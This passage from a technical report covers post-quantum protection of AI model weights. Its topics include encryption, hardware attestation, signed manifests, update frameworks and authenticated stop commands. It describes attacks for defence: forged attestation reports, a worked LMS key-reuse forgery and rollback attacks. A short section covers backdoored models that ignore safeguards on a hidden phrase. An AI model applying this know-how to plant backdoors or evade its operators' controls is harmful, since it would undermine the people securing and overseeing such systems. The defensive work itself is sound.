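The developer may also want to re-encrypt the current version under a new file key. The removed site might have kept the 32-byte key but not the terabyte of weights, and that key would decrypt any old copy the site obtained later. Re-encryption takes just over eight minutes at 2 GB a second, but the developer also has to replace the old copies in caches and backups.

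Envelope encryption doesn't replace the hybrid TLS connection. A site may keep the same private key for years, and anyone who steals it can decrypt every file encrypted to the matching public key. TLS uses new keys for each connection, so someone who recorded the transfer can't use the stolen key to reach the header. Envelope encryption also doesn't prove who made the file, because anyone can encrypt a file to a public key.

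### Releasing the key only to an approved machine

A site that holds its own private key can open the file on any computer, including an administrator's laptop. The developer can prevent this by giving the private key to a key service, which releases the file key only to machines that pass attestation. Each machine has to present a report, signed by its processor, that identifies its hardware and software.

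Attestation usually goes with confidential computing, in which the processor keeps a virtual machine's memory encrypted so that even the operator of the server can't read it. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, describe AMD's version. With an ML-KEM key added for the example model, the chain from the chip's manufacturer to the released key works like this:

1. AMD builds secret values into each chip during manufacture. The chip's security processor derives a signing key from those secrets and the current firmware version.
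2. AMD's root key signs an intermediate key, which signs a certificate for the chip's key.
3. When the virtual machine starts, the security processor hashes its initial memory, page by page, into a 48-byte measurement. Changing one byte or loading the pages in a different order gives a different result.
4. The virtual machine generates an ML-KEM key pair and gets a random number from the key service. It hashes the number together with its public key and asks the security processor for a report that includes this hash.
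5. The security processor signs the report, which is about 1 KB long, with an elliptic-curve signature (ECDSA) on the curve P-384.
6. The key service checks the signature and the certificates, ending at a copy of AMD's root key that it already holds, and makes sure that AMD hasn't revoked the chip's certificate. It then checks that the measurement is on its approved list, that debugging is off, that the firmware is recent enough, and that the hash matches the random number and the ML-KEM key.
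7. The key service unlocks the file key, locks it again to the virtual machine's ML-KEM key, and sends it.

The field for the hash holds only 64 bytes, which is too small for a 1,568-byte ML-KEM public key but large enough for a hash of it. A developer can therefore use post-quantum encryption for the released file key on existing chips, without waiting for AMD to change how it signs reports. This should be an early priority, because if the virtual machine used an RSA or elliptic-curve key instead, an eavesdropper could record step 7, recover the file key after Q-day and open any stolen copy of the file.

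The measurement typically covers the firmware, the operating system's kernel and the first files it loads, but not software that the machine loads from disk later, which may include the program that runs the model. To cover that software too, the developer can put a hash of the disk image into the kernel's start-up settings, which are part of the measurement, and have the kernel reject any data that doesn't match. Even then, the report identifies the software but doesn't show that it is free of bugs, so an approved program could still have a flaw that leaks the weights.

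The weights also have to get from the virtual machine to the GPUs. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains that each GPU has its own signing key, built in during manufacture, and that NVIDIA's attestation service checks the GPU's report together with the processor's before the virtual machine gets any model decryption keys. In NVIDIA's tests with a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model, confidential computing reduced output by 1% to 7.5%. That is a modest reduction in exchange for protecting valuable weights, though NVIDIA sells the hardware it tested.

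*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes two ways to move data between a virtual machine and a GPU. One uses a direct encrypted link, which both the processor and the GPU have to support. The other passes encrypted data through ordinary memory that other software on the server can read, so a dishonest operator could record the encrypted weights there. If the virtual machine and the GPU use elliptic curves to agree on the encryption key, and the operator records that exchange too, the operator could decrypt the weights with a future quantum computer, which is another case of harvest now, decrypt later. The white paper does not specify the encryption algorithms, so a developer should ask NVIDIA which ones are used before sending weights that must stay secret for ten years to someone else's data centre.

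If the data centre operator runs the key service, it can add its own software to the approved list. In a review of TDX, Intel's equivalent technology, Google notes that customers can let a third party check the reports but must "ultimately own that decision". For the example model, the developer should control the approved list, even when the bank owns the machines.

This arrangement still gives limited protection against the bank itself. AMD's design assumes that whoever houses the server won't physically attack it, and Asad and colleagues cite several practical attacks that tamper with a server's memory hardware. Confidential computing protects weights better from compromised software at a cloud provider than from a determined customer who houses the server.

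### What the chip makers use today

Quantum computers pose little threat to the memory encryption, which uses AES-128 on AMD's older EPYC 7003 (Milan) processors and AES-256 on later generations. The signatures on the reports are vulnerable to quantum computers.

| Vendor | Signature on attestation reports | Announced post-quantum support |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | ECDSA with P-384 | LMS only, on EPYC 9006 processors |
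| Intel | ECDSA, so far with P-256 for TDX | Firmware and microcode first; the "full stack" on all new platforms by 2030 |
| NVIDIA | ECDSA with P-384 on GB200 switch components; probably the same on GPUs | Apparently none for attestation |

AMD does not say what its LMS support covers, but it is probably for checking the chip's firmware. LMS would be awkward for attestation because the chip would have to keep track of which one-time keys it had used.

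In its annual platform security report, Intel (2026) says its server processors have had quantum-resistant memory encryption and checks on microcode (the processor's internal instructions) since 2024, and that its work on firmware signatures is "nearing completion". The roadmap doesn't mention TDX reports, although the 2030 commitment should include them if "full stack" means what it appears to.

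Intel's use of P-256 is a more immediate concern. The unconfirmed reports of a break in December 2026 were about this curve, and if they are true, someone might be able to forge TDX reports with ordinary computers. A developer that can choose between processors has a reason to prefer AMD's P-384 for now, but the recent attacks on AMD's chips, described below, make it a weak one.

NVIDIA lists P-384 as the only signature option for attesting the components of its GB200 switch systems. Most of these components attest through SPDM, a standard protocol that lets components inside a server prove their identity. Standards groups have added post-quantum algorithms to SPDM, according to Yahoo Finance's *Industry Standards Groups Advance Security with SPDM Standard and Post-Quantum Cryptography Support*. Intel's *Securing the Future* says the company is working on post-quantum support for SPDM. But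 NVIDIA documents SPDM version 1.1, which predates those algorithms, even for recent parts such as its NVLink6 switch chip.

### How a forged report defeats the encryption

Suppose an attacker has a copy of the encrypted terabyte and, after Q-day, recovers the private key of AMD's root or of a single AMD chip that the key service would accept. The attacker can then write a report for a machine that doesn't exist, with an approved measurement and a hash of both the attacker's ML-KEM key and the key service's random number. The report passes every check in step 6, so the key service locks the file key to the attacker's key and sends it. The attacker can now decrypt the model without breaking AES-256 or ML-KEM.

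Attackers may not need a quantum computer to forge attestation reports. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used only software to extract the secret from which AMD's Milan processors derive their signing keys. With that secret, an attacker can forge reports for any firmware version on an affected chip. Asad and colleagues note that the flaw Shen and Qin used to get in has since been patched. Tom's Hardware reports that researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed another software attack, "Fabricked", in April 2026, which lets a malicious cloud host read protected memory and forge reports (*Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*). Post-quantum signatures would not have stopped either attack, because both exploited flaws in the chips and their firmware.

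The key service should therefore require more than a valid attestation report. The most useful addition is a second credential that doesn't depend on the chip maker, such as an ML-DSA key or a pre-shared symmetric key that the developer installs when setting up the machine. An attacker who can forge AMD's signatures with a quantum computer would still have to steal that credential.

The developer can also record each chip's public key at installation and accept only those keys. An attacker would then have to break a particular chip's key, and breaking AMD's root would no longer be enough. The key service should also count its releases. If a data centre runs 50 copies of the example model on 50 machines, the service should hold a fifty-first request until someone has investigated it. This check takes little effort and works against both kinds of forgery, although an attacker might get around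 it by making a request in place of a machine that is offline.

Like other signatures, those on attestation reports need replacing by Q-day, and servers bought in 2027 may well still be running then.

### Old files and backups

Suppose the developer has a terabyte backup from 2024, with the weights encrypted using AES-256 and the file key locked with RSA. The developer can unlock the file key and lock it again with ML-KEM in a fraction of a second, without re-encrypting the weights. This doesn't protect copies that someone has already taken, because each still contains the RSA-locked key.

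Locking the same file key again also leaves newer copies at risk. An attacker who kept only the old header, which is a few hundred bytes long, could use it to open a copy of the terabyte backup stolen years later, because the file key hasn't changed. The developer should instead encrypt the backup again under a new file key, lock that key with ML-KEM, and delete the old version everywhere.

Some old copies are hard to reach, such as tapes in a distant vault. Administrators often make these unreadable by destroying the private key. With RSA, this works only until Q-day, so someone has to find the tapes and wipe or destroy them. If a backup's file key is instead locked with another AES key, as is common in cloud storage, destroying that AES key is enough as long as nobody else has a copy. The developer should check how each archive locks its keys before spending weeks re-encrypting everything.

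For copies that are already in someone else's hands, the owner can only limit the damage:

- Access logs may show which versions someone could have copied, and so which models an attacker might be able to run after Q-day.
- Any passwords or access keys stored with the weights need replacing now.
- An attacker with the old weights can search them at leisure for prompts that defeat the model's safeguards. Some of those prompts may also work on newer models trained from the same base, so the developer should run the same search first.
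- If the old model could help someone cause serious harm, the time until Q-day is a chance to strengthen defences that don't depend on keeping the weights secret.

These steps matter most for the ten-year weights.

### Updates that devices send back

Some models are also trained on the devices that run them, through federated learning. Each device trains its copy of the model on local data and sends the changed weights to the developer's server. The server averages the changes, updates the shared model and sends it out again. The local data stays on the device, but the changes can reveal information about that data, so they need encryption too.

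Envelope encryption also works for updates sent from devices to the server. Each device encrypts its update with a new AES key and wraps that key using the server's ML-KEM public key. If 10,000 devices each send 100 MB, the updates total a terabyte and the wrapped keys add about 16 MB. One private key can decrypt all of these updates, so the server should generate a new key pair for each round and delete the old private key afterwards. Someone who later breaks into the server then can't decrypt updates recorded in earlier rounds.

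*Distributed Quantum Learning over Near-term Devices* (Pokharel, Shaon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which small quantum computers train a shared model and send their updates to a central server under lattice-based encryption. A program on the server estimates the current threat from network conditions, then chooses one of three security levels and how often to change keys. On hardware that stood in for the quantum computers' control boards, this cut the time spent on security by about 49% compared with always using a high level. The program identified threats with over 91% accuracy.

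The saving is real for boards that are often no more powerful than a Raspberry Pi, but it applies only to the time spent on security, which may be a small part of a training round. The design is also weak against "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks. Recording traffic doesn't disturb the network, so the program may detect no threat and choose the lowest level while an attacker is listening. Nobody can break even the smallest version of ML-KEM today, so this reduces the safety margin but isn't an immediate danger. Still, most developers would do better to use ML-KEM-1024 all the time and look for savings elsewhere.

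Some federated systems also hide each update from the developer. In secure aggregation, a common method, each pair of devices shares a secret random number. One device adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. If two updates are 5 and 8 and the secret number is 40, the server receives 45 and −32. The server can add these to get the total, 13, but cannot recover either update.

The devices usually agree on these secret numbers with Diffie-Hellman, so after Q-day anyone who had recorded the public keys and the disguised updates, including the developer, could work out every individual update. ML-KEM fixes this but needs more messages. With Diffie-Hellman, each device publishes one key that works with all the others, whereas ML-KEM also needs a ciphertext for every pair of devices. With ML-KEM-1024, 100 devices would need 4,950 ciphertexts, or about 7.8 MB. 10,000 devices would need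 about 78 GB, so a system of that size would have to split its devices into smaller groups.

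## Signing model weights and updates

Envelope encryption hides the example model but doesn't show who made it. The receiver needs a signature for that, and the signature has to stay with the file because copies may outlast the TLS connection by years.

### Hashing, signing and checking the model

The developer signs a manifest, a short document that lists every part of the model with its hash. For the example model, the procedure is:

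1. The training cluster divides the terabyte into 200 parts of 5 GB and computes the SHA-384 hash of each. At 48 bytes per hash, all 200 take up 9.6 KB.
2. It writes the manifest, which gives the name, length and hash of each part, together with the model's name and version number.
3. The developer signs the manifest with ML-DSA-87, which produces one signature of 4,627 bytes.
4. The receiver checks that signature against a public key it already trusts. It then hashes each part and compares the result with the manifest.
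5. It loads the model only if every part matches and the folder contains no files that the manifest doesn't list.

The receiver has to check the signature before relying on any of the hashes, which an attacker could replace along with the weights.

Hashing takes up nearly all the time needed to verify signed model weights. Campbell (2026), in *AI Supply Chain Security*, says that checking an ML-DSA-65 signature takes 54 microseconds and assumes that ordinary software hashes about 500 MB a second. At that speed, hashing a terabyte takes 33 minutes, or less than two minutes if 20 processor cores hash different parts at once and the disks can keep up. If one 5 GB part arrives damaged, the developer has to resend only that part.

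The manifest should cover the model's settings and chat template as well as its weights. The chat template is the text that the software wraps around each user's message. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works through such templates when the publisher has signed only the weights. Signing the whole bundle and checking it when the model runs prevents the attack, but the paper notes that publishers on open model hubs rarely do this.

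For an encrypted release, the developer should sign a hash of the unencrypted weights. The signature then remains valid if someone re-encrypts the file under a new key, and it covers exactly what the machine loads.

### Pre-hashed ML-DSA

ML-DSA first hashes whatever it signs, so a developer could in principle give it a terabyte of weights. However, the private key normally sits in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that would then have to take in the whole terabyte. FIPS 204 offers a variant, HashML-DSA, that signs a hash computed elsewhere. Signatures from the two versions are not interchangeable, and *CNSA 2.0 and New Security Requirements* (Stern, 2026) confirms that the NSA accepts only ordinary ML-DSA.

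This confused some specialists. In *Updates to the CNSA 2.0 FAQ*, Saarinen (2025) pointed out that the NSA requires SHA-384 or SHA-512, but ordinary ML-DSA uses neither internally. He had thought HashML-DSA was the only certifiable way to use ML-DSA with either hash.

A manifest avoids the problem. FIPS 204, quoted in *Question regarding pure vs. pre-hash ML-DSA*, says that applications often hash large content themselves and sign the hash along with other information. ML-DSA signs the manifest as an ordinary message of perhaps 20 KB that contains SHA-384 hashes. The signing system also receives the model's name and version, not just a hash, so it can refuse to sign a version number twice.

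SHA-384 is slightly weaker than the rest of the scheme. FIPS 204 calls for a hash as strong as the signature, which for ML-DSA-87 means 256 bits of security. SHA-384 provides 192, since finding two files with the same hash takes about 2^192 steps. A questioner in *ML-DSA-87, SHA-384, and CNSA 2.0* asked whether this rules out SHA-384. The NSA lists it as acceptable, and 2^192 steps is far more than any attacker could compute. A developer who wants the hash to match the signature's strength can use SHA-512, which adds 3.2 KB to the manifest.

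### What model-signing tools do now

The most widely backed format is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens et al., 2025) describes an OMS signature as a separate file containing a list of hashes and one signature over the list. One signature can cover weights, settings and datasets together. The signer may use a plain key, a company's own certificates or Sigstore, a free service for signing software.

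Sigstore lets developers sign without managing a long-lived key. The developer logs in with an existing account, such as a GitHub or Google account, and Sigstore's certificate authority issues a short-lived certificate for a temporary key. The developer uses the key once, and Sigstore records the signing in a public log.

Companies have begun to adopt model signing. Mihai Maruseac, who leads OpenSSF's AI working group, said in OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026) that NVIDIA signs the new models on its hub. Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, has worked with the group to create signatures on upload and check them on its servers. Red Hat's *Release Notes* list model signing as a technology preview. Maruseac hopes that frameworks such as PyTorch will eventually check signatures just before loading a model. This would be safer than checking only after download, because someone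 could alter the files before they are loaded.

Post-quantum support is still missing from the standard tools. The documentation for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the main OMS software, requires keys stored in hardware to use the elliptic curves P-256, P-384 or P-521. When Maruseac described the plans for versions 1.2 and 2 in July 2026, he mentioned new kinds of signed statements but no post-quantum signatures.

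Sigstore has used the P-256 curve for most of its signatures, as *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, explains. December's unconfirmed reports of a break concerned this curve, so a developer who relies on the defaults may have a problem well before Q-day. Trail of Bits has made the algorithm configurable and written ML-DSA and LMS code in Go, Sigstore's language. This shows the new design can accommodate both algorithms, but doesn't make them available on the public service.

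A developer who needs post-quantum signatures now can add them without waiting for OMS. *ML-DSA for JSON Object Signing and Encryption (JOSE)* (Prorock and Steele, 2026) defines a standard way to attach an ML-DSA signature to a JSON file, the usual format for a manifest. The receiver's own settings must fix the algorithm. Trail of Bits recalls that some software for web login tokens let each token name its own algorithm and accepted "none", so anyone could forge a token.

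### ML-DSA, SLH-DSA or LMS

Signature size hardly matters when the model weights take up a terabyte, so the choice of signature algorithm depends on how long the receiver will rely on it and how many signatures the developer needs.

| | ML-DSA-87 | SLH-DSA-256s | LMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | 4,627 bytes | 29,792 bytes | Typically 1 to 3 KB |
| Signatures per key | No practical limit | No practical limit | Fixed in advance, for example 1,024 |
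| Signer must track used keys | No | No | Yes |
| Security rests on | Lattices | A hash function | A hash function and never reusing a key |
| NSA approval | All signatures | None | Software and firmware only |

ML-DSA-87 suits the data centre and the bank because the developer can update their software if someone finds a better attack on lattices. The disconnected device should check SLH-DSA or LMS signatures, for the reasons given earlier. One manifest can carry both an ML-DSA-87 and an SLH-DSA-256s signature, which total about 34 KB, as long as each receiver requires the one it was set up to check.

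Stern (2024) likewise recommends LMS and XMSS for hardware with tightly controlled updates, and ML-DSA where many sources sign large volumes of code. Sigstore (2025) chose ML-DSA over SLH-DSA for its smaller signatures and called schemes like LMS very difficult to implement safely. Sigstore also marks the NSA's advice to use LMS as superseded, but Stern still recommends LMS for software and firmware in his 2026 slides. Model weights may not count as software, so a developer selling to a national security customer should ask before using LMS to sign them.

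### How reusing an LMS key lets an attacker forge

LMS keeps its one-time signatures short with chains of hashes. Suppose a toy fingerprint has two digits, each between 0 and 15. For each digit, the developer picks a secret, hashes it 15 times, and puts the final value in the public key. To sign a 3, the developer reveals the value after three hashes. The receiver hashes it 12 more times and checks that the result matches the public value.

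Anyone who sees the value for 3 can hash it once more to get the value for 4. The developer therefore also signs a checksum, the total number of hashes remaining in the chains, using two more chains. Raising a digit lowers the checksum, so an attacker would have to run a checksum chain backwards, which they can't do.

Suppose the developer signs the fingerprint (3, 12). The checksum is 12 + 3 = 15, or (0, 15) as two base-16 digits. The signing server then crashes, and staff restore a backup from before that signature, so the server reuses the one-time key for the next release. That release's fingerprint is (10, 2), with a checksum of 5 + 13 = 18, or (1, 2).

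In each of the four chains, the attacker takes the earlier of the two revealed values, which gives positions 3, 2, 0 and 2. To sign (7, 8), whose checksum of 15 is again (0, 15), the attacker needs positions 7, 8, 0 and 15, and can reach all of them by hashing forwards. Either signature alone would have allowed no forgery, but with both the attacker can produce valid signatures for 160 of the 256 possible fingerprints.

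The most compact version of LMS with a 256-bit hash has 34 chains of 255 steps, so a given fingerprint is much less likely to fit. But the attacker can keep changing an unimportant weight and rehashing until one fits. A rough calculation suggests this would take about 100 billion attempts, which a graphics card could make in minutes. The attack doesn't require a quantum computer, and both genuine signatures look normal.

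The signing system should therefore save the number of the next unused key before it releases a signature. A crash then wastes a key instead of causing one to be reused. After restoring a backup, staff should skip well past any key the system might have used. They can also check old releases for reused keys, because every LMS signature includes its key's number. If they find a reused key, they have to retire the whole LMS key.

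Signing at two sites is harder because they cannot safely use copies of the same LMS key. A multi-tree version of LMS can give each site its own branch under one public key, but the NSA allows only single trees, according to the announcement quoted in Preuß Mattsson's *New FAQ for CNSA 2.0*. A developer bound by those rules can give each site a separate LMS key and have devices trust both. With a few releases a year, signing everything at one site is simpler.

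### Old updates with valid signatures

An attacker may be able to do harm without forging a signature. Suppose version 8 of the bank's model fixes a flaw in version 7. In a rollback attack, the attacker sends version 7 again, and its signature is still valid. In a freeze attack, the attacker blocks version 9 and keeps telling the bank that version 8 is the latest. In a mix-and-match attack, the attacker combines the weights from version 9 with the tool permissions from version 7, and every signature passes if the developer signed each file separately.

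The Update Framework (TUF) is an open specification that addresses all of these. It divides signing among four roles, each with its own keys, version numbers and expiry dates. A role can have a threshold, which is the number of its keys that must sign. TUF leaves the thresholds and expiry dates to the developer, and those below are reasonable choices for the example model.

| Role | What it signs | Keys required | Expires after |
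|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys and thresholds of all four roles | 3 of 5, kept offline | 1 year |
| Targets | The hash and length of each released file | 2 of 3, kept offline | 3 months |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of the current targets lists | 1 | 1 week |
| Timestamp | The hash and version of the latest snapshot | 1, kept online | 1 day |

The bank's update software first looks for a new root list, which must carry enough signatures from both the old root keys and the new ones. It then fetches the timestamp, the snapshot, the targets list and finally the model, checking each against the one before. The software stores the version numbers it has seen and rejects lower ones, which stops a rollback. The snapshot specifies which lists belong together, so the software rejects a mix of old and new ones. If an attacker freezes the bank on version 8, the timestamp expires within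 a day and the software detects that its information is out of date.

The software can't determine whether an attacker or a broken network caused the delay. The bank should normally keep the current model running and alert its staff, because an automatic shutdown would let anyone who can block the connection stop the model.

If version 9 has problems, the developer can release version 8's weights again as version 10. The new manifest contains the same 200 hashes as version 8's, so a bank that kept the version 8 file has almost nothing to download.

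Thresholds protect against stolen keys better than against broken algorithms. An attacker with a fast quantum computer can break three elliptic-curve root keys almost as easily as one. A role that requires one ML-DSA and one SLH-DSA signature would survive a break of either algorithm. A threshold of two doesn't guarantee this if the role has two ML-DSA keys and one SLH-DSA key, because an attacker who breaks ML-DSA can forge both required signatures. A root list with five ML-DSA-87 keys and three signatures takes about 27 KB, so post-quantum signatures don't make TUF metadata too large.

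An attacker who controls the necessary keys even briefly can sign version 999,999,999, and receivers will then reject every genuine update as too old. TUF allows recovery by replacing the timestamp and snapshot keys, which makes receivers delete the version numbers they stored for those roles. The disconnected device can't recover this way if its version counter is in hardware and can only increase. It should refuse any update that jumps more than, say, 100 versions.

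Expiry dates don't help a device that gets its updates from a hand-carried drive, because its clock may be wrong. The device can reject a rollback but can't detect a freeze. The person carrying the drive should confirm the latest version number with the developer by another route and compare it with the number on the device's screen.

### Transparency logs

A transparency log can expose a forged signature even if it passes verification. The log is a public list that the operator can add to, but nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. The operator combines the entries into a single hash, using the same kind of tree as LMS, and signs it to produce a checkpoint. Proving that a particular release is in a log of a million takes 20 hashes.

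If the bank accepts only logged releases, the attacker has to publish the forged release in the log, where the developer can see an entry it didn't make. In *Dual-sign checkpoint with PQC signing algorithm*, Hayden-IO uses this argument to propose signing Sigstore's checkpoints with both an elliptic-curve method and ML-DSA-65 before replacing the other signatures. Starting with the checkpoint makes sense because an attacker who could forge it could show the bank a false log that the developer never sees.

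*Quantum Proofing Sigstore* (Conner, 2026) demonstrates this approach and two ways to protect Sigstore's certificates. One adds a second, post-quantum signature to every certificate, and the other signs certificates in batches.

| Design | Proof sent with each signed file | What has post-quantum protection |
|---|---|---|
| Sigstore now | 6.5 KB | Nothing |
| Post-quantum log | 16.9 KB | Log |
| Post-quantum log and second certificate signature | 43.6 KB | Log and certificate |
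| Post-quantum log and batched certificates | 15.1 KB | Log and certificate |

In all these designs, the signature on the model remains classical unless the signer chooses a post-quantum key. The sizes matter to a service that handles huge numbers of small software packages, but even 43.6 KB is trivial next to a terabyte of weights. A developer running a private Sigstore could therefore choose the second certificate signature, which also works with existing software, whereas batching would require every client to change. Blauzvern's *Simplicity through Transparency* describes a planned redesign that would reduce the proof to little more than a signed checkpoint.

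A log can reveal a forged release to someone monitoring it, but it can't block the release. The bank could wait 24 hours after a release appears in the log before installing it, so that the developer has time to object. This would also delay urgent fixes, so the bank might let them skip the wait if they carry a second signature. The disconnected device can check proof on the drive that the release was logged, but it can't find out whether the developer has since disowned the release.

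### Adapters, partial updates and compressed copies

Many updates change only part of a model. If an update replaces 6 of the 200 parts, the developer sends those parts (30 GB) and a new manifest with all 200 hashes, 194 of them unchanged. The receiver checks the complete model against the manifest before loading it. If the developer sends only the differences between old and new weights, the manifest should still list the hashes of the finished parts so that the receiver can detect errors in applying the differences.

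Campbell suggests signing only the change and adding that signature to the earlier record, but admits that nobody has proved this as safe as signing the full result. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) also calls for re-signing only what has changed. At this scale, doing so saves little data because a complete manifest is only about 20 KB. Retraining that changes every weight, even slightly, would alter all 200 hashes.

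An adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes how a larger model behaves. A valid adapter attached to the wrong model may weaken its safeguards, so the adapter's manifest should include the hash of the base model's manifest. The receiver can then reject the adapter if it is paired with any other model.

Customers often run a compressed copy of a model, with each weight rounded to about four bits. Compression changes every byte, so the developer's signature no longer matches. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined the 200 most downloaded repositories of compressed models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. Of the 198 they could assess, none recorded everything needed to recreate the compressed file exactly from the original weights.

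The missing information was often minor. For four repositories, Liu and Tsai added one compiler setting and, for some models, the publisher's exact recipe for rounding different parts. They then reproduced seven of eight target files bit for bit on ordinary PC processors. One compiler setting also made different machines produce identical files, with almost no loss of quality. The trial was small and used selected models, so it doesn't show how many of the 198 would work.

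The simplest solution is for the developer to make and sign each compressed version. If the bank compresses the model, it should sign its own manifest containing the hash of the developer's manifest and all the compression settings. Checking that the original and compressed models approximately match isn't enough. In Liu and Tsai's tests, random changes to about 0.2% of the weights could pass as harmless rounding differences, and a targeted change could also escape detection.

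### Signing old releases again

Once quantum computers can forge elliptic-curve signatures, such a signature on a 2024 model no longer proves that the model is genuine. The developer has to sign old releases again while it can still tell which copies are genuine. The old manifest's SHA-256 hashes remain secure, so the developer can add an ML-DSA or SLH-DSA signature to the manifest without changing the weights. It should first hash its archived files and compare the results with the manifest, in case someone has altered the archive.

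Some signers may have closed down or lost their keys. Before Q-day, a customer can record those signers' old manifests and signatures in a log that uses post-quantum checkpoints. After Q-day, the customer can accept an old signature that was in the log before the cutoff date and reject one that appears later.

A new signature must not make an old, flawed model installable again. The developer can mark the manifests for old releases "archive only" or sign them with a separate key that update software doesn't trust. The developer should not re-sign releases that no one has a reason to verify.

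### Proposals for post-quantum provenance

A manifest identifies the files but doesn't record how the developer made them. Campbell's proposal, MBOM-PQC, would add a signed record of the training data, base model, software and computers used to make the model. The record would have both a classical and an ML-DSA signature, with SLH-DSA for long-term archives. Campbell calculates that the signatures, certificates and formatting add only 11.8 KB, regardless of the model's size.

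Campbell states that the design has not been tested empirically. The size estimate is believable because it comes mainly from published standards. The assumption that developers can fill in the record is much less believable, since many don't know or won't disclose what went into the models they build on. Liu and Tsai found that publishers left out information even about a single compression step, which supports this doubt. MBOM-PQC also lets older software check only the classical signature, which would leave that software open to forgeries after Q-day.

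*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) proposes ML-DSA-65 signatures on the manifests at every stage of training. Like Campbell, it warns of quantum forgery under the name "harvest now, forge later", which is misleading because collecting signatures before Q-day doesn't help a forger. *QCIVET* (2026) lists MBOM-PQC among the post-quantum proposals but addresses a different problem, how to check workflows that include quantum computers. Conner's prototypes are better evidence that post-quantum signing works in practice, although they cover signatures and logs rather than training history.

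### Backdoors in signed models

A model can pass all of these checks and still contain a backdoor, such as a hidden phrase that makes it ignore its safeguards. If someone poisoned the training data or altered the weights before the developer computed the hashes, the signature covers the backdoor too. Maruseac notes that nobody can tell from the weights whether a model is malicious, and mentions interns who sabotaged one another's training runs. An attacker can also design weights that behave normally until someone compresses them. Recreating the compressed file exactly, as Liu and Tsai recommend, would then reproduce the backdoor.

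The developer therefore has to test the model's behaviour and protect the training process separately from signing. Once someone finds a backdoor, signed records that link each model to its training data and base model let the developer trace which other releases may have inherited it and tell customers which versions to remove.

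## Authenticating instructions to a running AI system

After the bank has checked and loaded the example model, the developer can still change the model's behavior by sending a message of a few dozen bytes. These messages need little secrecy, but an attacker could do harm by forging, blocking or replaying them.

| Instruction | If an attacker forges it | If an attacker blocks it | If an attacker replays an old one |
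|---|---|---|---|
| Change of settings or permissions | The model gains a power, such as making payments | A power that the developer withdrew stays in force | A withdrawn power returns |
| New system prompt (standing instructions that the software puts before every conversation) | The attacker decides how the model behaves | The model keeps following flawed instructions | Flawed instructions return |
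| Pause or resume | An outage, or a paused model restarts | The model keeps running, or stays paused | A paused model restarts |
| Shutdown | An outage | The model keeps running | A second outage |
| Usage licence, which a chip checks before it will compute | A stolen chip keeps working | A legitimate chip stops | One licence lasts forever |

### A stop command, field by field

Suppose the developer wants to stop the model at the bank. A workable command has six fields.

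| Field | Bytes | Content | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 16 | The bank's installation number | Someone redirecting a stop meant for a test machine |
| Action | 2 | "Stop" | Confusion with "pause" or "resume" |
| Sequence number | 8 | 42 | Replay of command 41 or earlier |
| Expiry | 8 | 24 hours after signing | An attacker holding the command back and delivering it next month |
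| Key identifier | 8 | Start of the public key's hash | The receiver checking against the wrong key |
| Signature | 4,627 | ML-DSA-87, covering the other five fields | Forgery, or a change to any field |

The receiver uses the key identifier to pick a key from its own list and checks that this key is allowed to sign stop commands. It then verifies the signature, checks the target and the expiry, and confirms that 42 is higher than the last number it accepted. The developer should include a fixed label such as "control command" in the signed data, so that nobody can pass off a signature on another document as a signature on a command. Both ends already know the label, so the message doesn't need to include it.

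The receiver has to save "42" and "stopped" in a single write. If it saved only the number and then lost power, it would restart the model when power returned and reject the genuine command as a repeat. The stop remains in force after the command's expiry, which only limits when the receiver may accept the command.

Spacecraft operators have long faced the same problem. The Aerospace Corporation lists freshness checks, nonces (numbers used only once) and sequence enforcement as defences against replayed spacecraft commands. *Authenticated encryption for space telemetry* (Savchenko, 2026) describes a similar format for emergency messages from a satellite, containing an asset number, a counter, a timestamp, the message and a 16-byte authentication tag. The receiver rejects any message whose counter or timestamp is no higher than that of the last message, or that is more than two seconds old.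 If the clock fails, ground staff can temporarily rely on the counter alone.

### The cost on a slow link

Savchenko's satellite link carries 9.6 kilobits a second. The table shows how long the stop command would take to send over that link, and how often it would arrive undamaged if one bit in 100,000 were still wrong after error correction.

| Authentication | Whole command | Time to send | Arrives undamaged |
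|---|---|---|---|
| 16-byte tag from a shared key | 58 bytes | 0.05 s | 99.5% |
| Elliptic-curve signature (P-384) | 138 bytes | 0.1 s | 99% |
| ML-DSA-44 | 2,462 bytes | 2.1 s | 82% |
| ML-DSA-87 | 4,669 bytes | 3.9 s | 69% |
| SLH-DSA-256s | 29,834 bytes | 25 s | 9% |

Damage to the command in transit may matter more than the delay. A four-second delay is acceptable for most stop commands, but a 30% failure rate is too high, so the sender should split each command into packets and resend any that the device reports as missing.

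The shared-key tag adds the least overhead and already resists quantum computers. Savchenko chose it partly because it needs no certificates, which a satellite may be unable to check during an emergency. However, the key stored on a device can also be used to forge commands to it, so every device needs a different key. A developer would then have to send each device its own command, and beyond about 80 devices those commands add up to more data than a single broadcast signed with ML-DSA-87. Distributing the keys also becomes harder as a fleet grows, which is one reason the European Space Agency project behind *End-to-End Quantum-Safe Security for Satellite Data Links (E2EQSS)* is adding ML-KEM and ML-DSA to satellite protocols that now use only symmetric keys.

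For a few devices on a very slow link, the developer can reasonably use the tag for instructions to stop and ML-DSA for instructions that grant new powers.

### Where the check belongs

A language model receives its instructions as text, and a forged developer message can contain the same words as a genuine one. The software around the model therefore has to check the signature and mark where each message came from. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, calls this mark a role. The application, not the model, always sets the role. OpenAI's own messages have the role "system", which outranks the roles for companies that build on the model and for their users.

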